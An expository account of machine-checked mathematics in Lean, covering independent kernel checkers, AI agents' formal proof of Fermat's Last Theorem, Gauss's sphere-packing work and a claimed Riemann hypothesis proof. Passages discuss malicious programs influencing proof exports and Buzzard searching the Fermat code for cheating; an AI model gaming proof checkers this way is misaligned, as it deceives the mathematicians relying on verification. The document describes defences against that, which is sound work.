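After the Collatz episode, the organization behind Lean promised more testing and more independent checkers. Some of the tools already existed. In 2025 Jason Rute had written that a comparator could reject a few good proofs but must never accept a bad one, whatever tactics or other programs the submitter used.

Exporting the proof is one way to separate it from those programs. Lean writes every definition and inference into a file in the kernel's simple language. The file contains nothing for the computer to run, so a checker can read it without running any of the submitter's code. A malicious program can still affect what goes into the file, so comparator compares the exported theorem with the reference file.

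Exporting a proof doesn't remove a bad expression from it. Lean's list of that summer's kernel fixes separates bugs that only a malicious program in the same process can exploit from bugs that survive export. Bugs that survive export also affect comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda.

Lean users can now choose from many external checkers. Joachim Breitner listed five checkers in the arena in February 2026, counting the official kernel. A copy of the arena's page from late November lists 36, including checkers written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The arena runs each one on a collection of valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97 invalid proofs, while nine other checkers accept at least one.

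Several of the 36 entries are versions of the same program, so they are not all independent checks. One checker that the Lean Kernel Arena has tested, sonanoda, is a modified copy of nanoda. Passing the tests is also only limited evidence that a checker is sound. Breitner reported in February that the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean had each passed every test, though not all at the same time. By the end of July, people had found a soundness bug in each. The tests are good for stopping old bugs from returning, but they can't include an example of a bug that nobody has thought of.

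### Checkers with a soundness proof

Two of the newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which discusses checking the Riemann proof with both programs, describes these formal proofs as "relative to set theory".

Carneiro explained in 2023 that such a proof for Lean's kernel has to establish two things. The first is that everything the program accepts is a theorem of Lean's logic. The second is that Lean's logic has a model in set theory, meaning that its statements can be read as statements about sets in a way that makes every theorem true. `False` is not true in the model, so it is not a theorem, and a program that accepts only theorems will never accept a proof of it.

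The second part assumes that set theory is free of contradiction. Carneiro's version uses the standard axioms plus infinitely many universes, sets so large that the ordinary ways of building new sets never lead outside them. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency.

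Carneiro was more worried about the first part, because a large program has "a lot of room for trivial errors". The Collatz bug was one such error. He later proved parts of Lean4Lean correct and found one soundness bug in the process. But Lean4Lean still contained the Collatz bug in 2026, so proving parts of a program correct does not rule out bugs in the rest.

Even a complete soundness proof of a checker's definition doesn't cover the compiled version that the computer runs. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a user also has to trust Lean's compiler. In the Trail of Bits bug, compiled code disagreed with its definition, and a similar fault in con-leche could make it accept a false proof despite its soundness proof. Con-ron is written in Rust, so it depends on a different compiler. Candle, which Kumar helped to write, is a version of HOL Light whose soundness proof covers the machine code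 that the computer runs.

The soundness proof also needs checking. If only con-leche checked it, an error in con-leche might lead it to accept a faulty proof of its own soundness. The arena includes a 669-megabyte export called con-leche, presumably the program with its soundness proof. The official kernel, nanoda and con-leche itself all accept it. The first two checks are the valuable ones because they come from other programs. A person still has to read the soundness theorem to make sure it states the right thing.

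To be useful, a checker must also accept valid proofs, since a program that rejected every proof would be sound. In the November results, con-leche accepts none of the invalid proofs but returns no verdict on 3 of them and 6 valid ones. It can check all of mathlib in 17 minutes, about half the time the official kernel needs, so it is practical for large proofs. Like any other checker, it can't determine whether a formal statement expresses the intended mathematics.

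## Fermat's Last Theorem: the human project and the machine formalization, 2024 to 2026

In August 2026, a few weeks after Lean's developers fixed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, AI agents at Anthropic finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard had been leading a human formalization since 2024 and expected part of it to take until 2029. Anthropic's proof did not end his project, because the project's main purpose was never to make certain that the theorem was true.

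### Buzzard's five-year plan

In 2023, Buzzard applied for a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, which gave him about £1 million for five years, starting in October 2024. He estimates that the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 2,000 to 3,000 pages, and earlier formalization projects had typically covered a few hundred at most. He therefore promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. He compares this to formalizing the papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles, about 150 pages in all, without the works they cite.

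He takes a different route from the one in those papers. Richard Taylor planned it, and it uses ideas from this century, especially those of Khare and Wintenberger. It avoids two of the deep theorems that Wiles relied on, and along the way it proves a more general result that would be useful elsewhere in number theory.

Buzzard had four reasons for the project. He wanted to test what Lean can do, add the objects of the Langlands program to it, and give people a version of the proof they can explore. Part of him also wanted to check that the proof was right, though he told his audience not to take this reason too seriously. Apart from Roby's mistake about divided powers, which had a published repair, he had found little to worry about.

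He and several collaborators spent most of 2025 defining a space of automorphic forms, which generalize modular forms, and proving that it has finite dimension. Mathematicians knew this in the 1960s, so he could have assumed it, but he formalized it because he wanted these objects in mathlib. By April 2026 the proof contained no `sorry`, and the group was moving the main definitions into the library.

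In early 2026 Buzzard wrote out a precise list of theorems from the 1980s and an informal argument that they imply Fermat's Last Theorem. One large step remained, a modularity lifting theorem, which shows that a curve is modular if a simplified version of its data comes from a modular form. He planned to lecture on its proof that summer, and his PhD student Andrew Yang had begun to formalize it. Buzzard also wanted to replace the 86-page blueprint for the first phase with one that starts from Fermat's theorem and lets readers open each step to see its argument.

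By mid-2026 the project had most of its argument on paper and some finished theory in Lean, but much of the formal work remained. In April, Buzzard said he couldn't see a way to formalize the whole proof by 2029, even with AI. He thought the obstacle was definitions. When he asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms in Lean, its first answer was wrong, its second less wrong and its third nearly right. By then he thought it would have been easier to write the definition himself. He challenged anyone who disagreed to have a machine formalize Mazur's theorem about elliptic curves, whose proof is a 150-page paper from 1977.

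### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

An AI system had already finished another human project that winter. In March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student in Lausanne, and Maryna Viazovska began formalizing her 2016 proof of the densest way to pack balls in eight-dimensional space. The company Math Inc. completed the formalization in February 2026 with its system Gauss. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the proof and what Gauss contributed.

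The densest packing of balls in eight dimensions, called E₈, has its centres at the points whose eight coordinates add up to an even number and are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers. The balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25 percent.

To prove that no packing does better, Viazovska used a bound that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Scale the packing so that no two centres are less than 1 apart, and choose a smooth function *f* that is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin. Its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves, must never be negative. The density is then at most

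*f*(0)/*f̂*(0) × the volume of a ball of radius 1/2.

The reason is easiest to see when the centres form a lattice, a regularly repeating grid, with one ball per volume *V* of space. By Poisson's summation formula, the values of *f* at the centres add up to 1/*V* times the sum of *f̂* over a related lattice. The sum of *f* is at most *f*(0), because *f* isn't positive at any centre except the origin. The sum of *f̂* is at least *f̂*(0), because none of its terms is negative. So *f̂*(0)/*V* is at most *f*(0). The density is the volume of one ball divided by *V*, so it can't exceed the bound.

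Viazovska found a function for which the bound is exactly π⁴/384. This proof is the nearest machine-formalized counterpart to Flyspeck, but it has no list of thousands of graphs and no linear programs. Experts also did not doubt it, whereas the *Annals* referees could not certify Hales's proof. Comparing five days of Gauss with Flyspeck's 20 person-years would therefore exaggerate how much faster the machine was.

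People also did much of the work. Before Gauss started, they had written a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, which defined a packing, its density and Viazovska's function and stated the main theorem. Gauss brought the total to about 80,000 lines in five days, and a later clean-up cut this to 60,000. One of the main gaps Gauss filled was the proof that the Fourier transform leaves one of the two components of Viazovska's function unchanged and reverses the sign of the other. This involves moving a path of integration that touches the edge of the region where the functions are defined. The team had not yet formalized the theorem that allows this.

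People wrote a quarter of the 80,000 lines. This figure understates their contribution because their lines included the main statement and its definitions, and Lean can't check whether these express the intended mathematics.

The human team hadn't planned for the project to end this way. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the age of AI*, recalls Hariharan coming to his office door, looking pale, after hearing the news. He also quotes Matt Ballard, who called what the company did "drive-by proving". Avigad considers the formalization alone "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the theorem and the team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library. That is a fair judgment of what the result added to mathematics, but the project also tested what AI could do. Within weeks Gauss had formalized the harder result in 24 dimensions, which builds on the eight-dimensional one,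 without further input from the team. Buzzard says this took about a week and 200,000 lines.

Cleaning up the eight-dimensional proof was harder than producing it. Gauss had written some proofs hundreds of lines long, repeated the same arguments in different places, and proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues were still working out how closely Gauss's proof followed their blueprint, and thought they might replace parts of it.

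### Eleven days in August

Anthropic's own account is the only source for how the Fermat run went. Tianyi Peng, who works at the company and leads a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far its AI model Claude could get with the theorem. Many copies of Claude worked in parallel as agents that used software tools and chose their own next steps. The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. These attempts still supplied about 7 percent of the lines in the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate.

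The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group had built so that many agents could work on a formalization at once. In an ordinary Lean project, contributors edit shared files, and when one file changes, Lean has to recheck every file that depends on it. Prove2Me stores every statement separately from its proof and doesn't allow changes to a statement after publication (Chen, Lu and colleagues, *Prove2Me*, 2026). Agents can prove a statement by assuming unproved ones, which become new tasks.

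For example, one agent could prove Fermat's Last Theorem on the assumption that a certain elliptic curve is modular. Other agents could then work on proving the modularity without compiling the first proof. Once they succeed, the platform automatically marks Fermat's theorem as proved. The Liquid Tensor Experiment used `sorry` for the same purpose, but people kept track of the plan. On Prove2Me, agents consult a graph that shows which statements depend on which and what remains open. They can also search plain-language descriptions of earlier results and submit disproofs of false statements.

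It is less clear how much of the success was due to the platform. DAPLab, Peng's laboratory at Columbia, cites the run as evidence that an agent's environment matters as much as the model. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the platform the only variable, but Anthropic doesn't say this, and the final attempt also had new software for running the agents. Chen and colleagues are more careful about their own smaller projects, writing that better models and a better platform arrived together and that only an experiment with a fixed model could separate the two effects.

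The agents followed an account of Wiles's argument that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor wrote in 1995. Suppose that *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* = *cᵖ* for some prime *p*. The argument uses the Frey curve,

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *aᵖ*)(*x* + *bᵖ*),

and derives a contradiction in three main steps.

1. Some points on the curve give zero when you add them to themselves *p* times. Symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute these points, and Mazur's work shows that this action cannot be split into simpler ones.
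2. Wiles's method shows that the curve is modular. It starts from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell about the prime 3, and switches to the prime 5 if 3 doesn't work.
3. Ribet's theorem then produces a modular form of a particular kind, called weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so neither does the counterexample.

Buzzard notes that the machine-written version of this argument works only when *p* is at least 17. For smaller odd primes, the proof relies on an earlier human formalization, which proved the theorem for all regular primes. The smallest irregular prime is 37, so that result covers every odd prime below 17. The agents adapted 106 files from that formalization and Buzzard's project combined, and took the opening steps from his blueprint.

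According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began on 7 August. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished the argument that evening. At about 10 p.m. on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement and the platform marked the whole theorem as proved.

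According to Anthropic, the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. They sometimes set priorities, for instance by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. Prove2Me normally requires people to approve the definitions and main intermediate results as well. In this run, agents instead reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them.

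These reviews caught several false statements but missed others at first. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a lemma whose justification assumed that if *r* times one map equals *r* times another, the maps are equal. This is wrong in the same way as assuming that 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock are the same because doubling either gives 2 o'clock. Another agent objected, and the reviewer found its mistake about an hour and a half before the theorem was finished. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time, but Lean would still have rejected any proof of the false lemma.

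A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is valid even if its intermediate definitions, such as that of a modular form, are badly chosen, because the theorem's statement involves only whole numbers and powers. This makes the theorem a safer target for machines than the liquid theorem, whose statement needed a folder of tests to check the definitions it uses.

### What Buzzard checked

The platform's mark wasn't a complete check, because Prove2Me compiles each proof separately and assumes the statements that the proof relies on. If one agent proved A from B and another proved B from A, both proofs would pass. The next morning Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later built them as a single Lean project, which rules out circular proofs. The company reports that the result uses only Lean's three standard axioms, that a comparator matched the theorem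 to mathlib's statement, and that nanoda also accepted the result. The company ran a version of nanoda modified to be faster.

Buzzard then compiled the published code himself and ran the comparator. On his blog Xena he wrote that it "checks out". By his count the code has more than 13.4 million lines, and on a 96-core machine it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib. So readers don't have to take the company's word that the proof was accepted, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat his check.

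He also looked for cheating, according to The Next Web. He asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the 100 or so it found, and saw that they defined a convenient tactic. This search could have missed something, since it relied on an agent to pick out the lines. But the proof also contains the theories a real proof needs, such as those of modular curves and Galois representations. Someone who had found a way to prove a contradiction in Lean wouldn't have needed any of them. Anthropic has since moved the code from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, which is later than the version that fixed the Collatz bug.

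Buzzard could not check how the proof came about. In his statement for Anthropic, he says that the work proves Fermat's Last Theorem, but he attributes the claim that it took 11 days to the company's researchers. Anthropic is also the only source for the number of failed attempts, the amount of human guidance and the computing used. The company published extracts from the agents' reasoning, but Claude chose most of them, and Anthropic says it has not independently verified the mathematics in them.

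### What the projects cost

Anthropic reports that the run produced about six billion output tokens, the short pieces of text a language model writes. The run used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At that model's public price of $50 per million output tokens, The Next Web calculates a cost of $300,000. This is only an illustration. Running its own model costs Anthropic less than the public price, but the calculation leaves out the text the agents read, the failed attempts, the staff, and the development of the model and the platform.

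The table puts this run beside the other projects.

| Project | People | Time | Lines of formal proof | Machine effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem | More than ten authors, several person-years | Finished in 2012 | 130,000 | Checking only |
| Kepler conjecture (Flyspeck) | 22 authors, about 20 person-years | 2003 to 2014 | 500,000 | About 5,000 processor-hours for the inequalities |
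| Liquid Tensor Experiment | 18 formalizers, hours unknown | 19 months | 73,000 | Checking only |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Human team, hours unknown | Nearly two years | 20,000 by people, 60,000 after Gauss and clean-up | Gauss, five days |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | No further input from the dimension 8 team | About a week | 200,000 | Gauss, computing unknown |
| Fermat, Buzzard's project | Buzzard and collaborators, about £1 million | 2024 to 2029, planned | Unfinished | Not applicable |
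| Fermat, Anthropic | Small team, hours unknown | 11 days | 13 million | Dozens of agents, about six billion output tokens |

The columns don't add up to a total cost for any project. Person-years measure human labour, while the 11 days are calendar time, during which dozens of agents worked at once. The line counts for Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment leave out comments and blank lines, but Anthropic's count includes about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. Later projects also had more existing work to build on. By 2026 people had spent eight and a half years writing mathlib's roughly 2.25 million lines, all of which the machine projects could use for free. Buzzard's £1 million also pays for work on the library and a readable account, so it isn't the price of a formal proof alone.

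At Hales's old estimate of one week per textbook page, formalizing 2,000 to 3,000 pages would take around 40 to 60 person-years, or 130 to 200 at Flyspeck's rate. Even if Anthropic's run actually cost several times the illustrative $300,000, that was probably much less than the salaries for that much skilled work.

The same $300,000 comes to $100 to $150 per page. Buzzard estimates that Meta's formalization of a combinatorics textbook cost about $200 per page, although its definitions were far simpler. The two figures cover different things, so the difference means little, but they suggest that harder mathematics did not make machine formalization enormously more expensive per page.

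Smaller projects may cost individuals very little. Chen and colleagues report that six agents, running on two people's subscriptions with a combined monthly price of about $400, formalized results from a textbook on bandit algorithms, a topic in decision-making under uncertainty. The agents wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days. The full costs may be higher, because a flat monthly fee can be less than the cost of the computing it covers.

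Mathematicians therefore learned much more from the Fermat run about what it takes to check a proof than about the theorem. Buzzard was already 99.9 percent sure of the proof, so a perfect check could raise his confidence by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The same kind of check could raise confidence far more for a recent theorem that only a few people understand, and he expects machines to start formalizing such research as it appears.

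### What the machine proof leaves undone

Anthropic's proof includes the part that Buzzard had postponed, since it assumes none of the deep theorems from the 1980s or earlier. But it proves only the cases of those theorems that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. According to its documentation, none of its versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles or Langlands and Tunnell should be cited as a formalization of the general theorem. A number theorist who needs Ribet's theorem for another problem will probably have to formalize more of it.

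This also explains how the agents got past the obstacle that Buzzard described in April. A definition in mathlib has to serve many different purposes, and the definition of a Riemannian manifold took months of experiment and review. The agents' definitions only had to work in one proof. For example, they defined modularity for a particular equation rather than for elliptic curves in general. Buzzard was wrong about how soon a machine could prove the theorem, but he still has a good case that useful definitions need careful planning.

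About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with Buzzard's project. Claude's answer, which Anthropic published, is quite critical of its own proof. About 40 percent of the theorems stated in the proof files also appear word for word in another file. About a fifth of the lines in those files are copies, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Separating the proofs let many agents work at once, but it also meant that they proved the same small facts repeatedly.

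Other AI-written proofs have a similar weakness. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib. It measured how much each proof was shortened by proving repeated pieces once and reusing them. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73 percent of the possible reduction in length, and those by OpenAI's systems achieved 31 percent.

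Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, which generate long proofs. Among proofs without these tactics, the figures are 86 and 55 percent. Aryal also found that 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter without the intermediate claims they state, compared with 13 percent of mathlib's. Mathlib is a demanding standard, since its reviewers want general results that others can reuse. The study also mainly covers OpenAI's proofs rather than the Fermat proof, but it suggests that poor reuse isn't just a side effect of Prove2Me.

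The Fermat proof is also hard to read. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because the comments mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. More than 900 files are longer than mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, and many lemmas have names that mean nothing to a person. The company published a written walk-through and web pages for browsing the proof, which Buzzard found easier to use than the code. Neither replaces the document he promised his funder, which will let people explore the modern proof, and he doubts Anthropic will write one.

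Maintenance is another problem, as it was for the Liquid Tensor Experiment. When Anthropic moved its proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26 percent of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 19 percent needed individual repairs. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard avoids many such repairs by moving general results into mathlib, whose maintainers keep them up to date.

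AI agents could presumably do a lot of the tidying themselves, so Claude's comparison describes the state of the code in August rather than a permanent limit. Agents can search for duplicates, write explanations and repair files after an upgrade, and Lean will detect any proof they break. But Lean can't check whether a definition will suit future users or whether an explanation helps anyone understand the proof, so for now people have to decide.

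Mathlib's reviewers also have little time for the machine-written proof. The library had around 3,000 open proposals for changes in September, more than 600 of them active in the review queue, according to The Next Web. It doesn't accept reviews by AI, and it requires anyone who submits AI-written code to understand all of it. Nobody could meet that requirement for the whole Fermat proof, because just reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than 460 days. Claude suggested that people write new, general versions of the most useful parts for mathlib, consulting the machine-written files as they work. Much of Buzzard's remaining work is of this kind, and he now has a complete proof to consult, although it follows a different route from his own.

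## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis: acceptance by formal check, autumn 2026

Flyspeck, the Liquid Tensor Experiment and both Fermat projects each started from an informal proof, which a bug in the proof assistant would not have affected. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs of two famous open problems. For one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had a readable proof. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year and nearly all are wrong, so the only good reason to believe this one was that the checkers accepted it.

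### Two claims about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

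OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026 and had written all of its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, following an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster said they had Lean-verified proofs of the three results they made public. He held back another, on blowup in a version of the equations with weaker friction, because Lean had not finished verifying it.

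Computational Complexity observes that people can now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they write it up in a form others can follow. Scholze's team spent 19 months formalizing a proof he had already written down. Once AI can write the formal version faster than people can write the paper, anyone competing for priority will publish the formal version first.

A reader of the blog asked how certain the Navier–Stokes result was after a Lean check. Another replied that an error in translating the theorem's statement into Lean was more likely than a bug in Lean itself, and that someone had presumably checked the statement carefully by then. For a problem this important, a public record of who checked the statement would be much better than assuming that someone did.

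The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution stronger than OpenAI's. It doesn't explain how the result is stronger or who has checked it, so based on this report alone, the result is still only a claim.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (12 November 2026), Buzzard writes that 290 of them, or 40 percent, came with Lean code, but elsewhere in the post he puts the share at around 45 percent. By either count, more than half had only an informal proof. OpenAI warned that the unformalized results could contain errors, according to The Next Web, and three of them were later retracted because of a sign error. Lean would not have accepted a proof with a wrong sign. Three retractions in about five weeks don't give an error rate, though, because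 few people can have read more than a handful of the papers.

Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem is right either. For around 38 of the 290 papers, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. The code might confirm the main result for the other 250 or so papers, about a third of the release.

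Other mathematicians have begun to fill the gaps. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), a paper on whether measurements at the surface of an object determine how its interior conducts electricity, lists several such efforts. It notes that OpenAI's Lean proof on this subject concerns a different theorem, about conductivities that the measurements fail to determine. Joris Roos formalized another October result, an estimate in harmonic analysis, from a blueprint based on OpenAI's argument.

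Buzzard proposed four questions for anyone who wants to rely on a Lean proof, especially one written by AI.

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

He stressed that for many of the October papers nobody had yet answered all four, though he had no reason to think any of the tests would fail.

The first question can be hard to answer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that mathlib lacks. Axiom Math recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed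 to have checked them carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some mistakes. A definition that accidentally left a group off the list would make the theorem false, so the proof should fail. But if a definition accidentally let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and still true, and Lean would accept the proof.

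### What Alpöge's five theorems state

The Riemann zeta function is easiest to define when *s* has real part greater than 1, where

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The Riemann zeta function has a standard extension to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

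The positions of the zeros limit how far the number of primes can differ from its estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the usual estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't exceed about 550.

One of OpenAI's October results had ruled out zeros with real part above 11/12, and Alex Kontorovich wrote a Lean proof of it. Alpöge's first theorem is the full hypothesis, as mathlib defines it:

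```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The conditions in brackets require that *s* is a zero, that it isn't one of the trivial ones, and that it isn't 1. The last condition is there because the function has no natural value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, July 2025) described this work on the zeta function and the formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

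The other four theorems state the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions. These resemble the zeta function but multiply each term by a number that depends on a remainder. Dividing by 4, for instance, gives

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

which mathematicians use to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 with those that leave remainder 3. The generalized hypothesis is that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part exactly 1/2. Alpöge's result covers all Dirichlet *L*-functions, whatever number you divide by.

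These theorems do not cover the much larger families of functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis". On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to some of them, the Dedekind zeta functions of two kinds of number system. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an outside check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and depends on three added axioms, which Axiom had disclosed. Each axiom stands for a published theorem, and someone still has to confirm that it matches that theorem.

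### The release of 20 November

Alpöge is a number theorist and a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic. Claude had earlier tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but found a new result about the zeros in the attempt. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the argument to understand it, while others had it formalized. In November the formal proof came out before anyone had studied its argument in this way.

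Alpöge posted a four-page note with a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, and an archive of Lean code in 14 parts. The archive has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) for the latter figure. There was no paper. The note put a prose version at more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November Alpöge said that this had been a joke and apologized, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

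He openly acknowledged how little of the proof he understood. Mint (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the gaps in his knowledge include higher-rank automorphic forms. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one does not fully understand.

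### How the argument works

Bartosz Naskręcki's online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), separates a hard estimate about primes from two well-understood steps that turn it into the Riemann hypothesis.

The estimate concerns a sum over prime powers. Give each prime power *pᵏ* up to *y* the weight (log *p*)(*y*/*pᵏ* − 1) and add up the weights. The total should be close to

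*y* log *y* − (1 + γ)*y*,

where γ is about 0.577. When *y* is one million, this is about 12.2 million. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the actual total differs from it by less than 50.

A zero with a real part of 0.6 would make the swings in this difference grow like *y*^0.6 instead of *y*^0.5. The proof rules out such zeros by showing that the difference stays below a bound only slightly larger than √*y* throughout certain long intervals from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), with *Y* as large as you like. A zero to the right of the line would eventually break this bound. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so any zero to the left would have a partner on the right. All the nontrivial zeros must therefore lie on the line. For the generalized version, the proof applies the same idea to combinations of such sums.

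The difficult part is proving the bound. Alpöge traces his approach to Stepanov's method, which proves a similar theorem about curves by constructing polynomials with roots repeated many times. Whole numbers don't have roots, so the proof needs a substitute. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, where *x* is the length of the sum. A theta lift carries functions from one group of symmetries to another. According to Root.cz, the proof constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with limits on their size. In the simplest case, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must have absolute value at least 2¹⁰⁰, so an upper bound below 2¹⁰⁰ gives a contradiction.

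### How the proof met Buzzard's four criteria

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their joint statement goes through each of Buzzard's four questions.

The first was unusually easy because the statement was already in mathlib and experts in both Lean and number theory had reviewed it. For the second, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Maier adds that an offline build produced an identical export, and that the mathlib files in the archive matched the official ones byte for byte.

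To answer the third question, volunteers put the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that imports only mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in the checker con-leche confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. On the fourth question, several checkers accepted the exported proof, including con-leche and con-ron, which have their own soundness proofs.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks. He compiled every file and confirmed that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), nanoda took just under 28 minutes to accept the proof. Lean4Lean at first stopped on five files when it reached its step limit, but accepted them after Sutherland raised it. He told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything being fishy was "approximately zero".

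Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the work separately and got the same results. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five results depend. Rubinstein ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Claude, and Claude had also helped to write the proof. Claude's part in both matters less because the verdicts came from ordinary programs and Rubinstein published the scripts and a dated log.

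The joint statement came slightly early. It lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier reports that the kernel was still checking the full export the next morning. The kernel stages of the main comparator run, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were also still running. The kernel had by then accepted all 175,187 files separately, so the longer runs were unlikely to fail.

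Having several checkers was especially useful here because parts of the code skip checks that Lean's front end normally makes. In July, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had bypassed the front end in a similar way to reach a bug in the kernel.

The checks also included a consequence of the theorem. For every whole number *n* above 5,040, Robin's inequality states that the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than

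*e*^γ *n* log log *n*.

For *n* = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the bound is about 39,878. Mathematicians have long known that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization gives a Lean proof of the inequality, and that proof has passed a full comparator run. Someone who suspects a mistake in mathlib's definition of the zeta function can therefore read a statement about divisors and logarithms instead, and rely on the published proof that this statement is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

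### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers soon tried to shorten the proof. They found that the final argument takes up 6.6 percent of the code, while the rest builds the theory it needs. Deleting all the code that the five theorems don't use would have shortened it by at most 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

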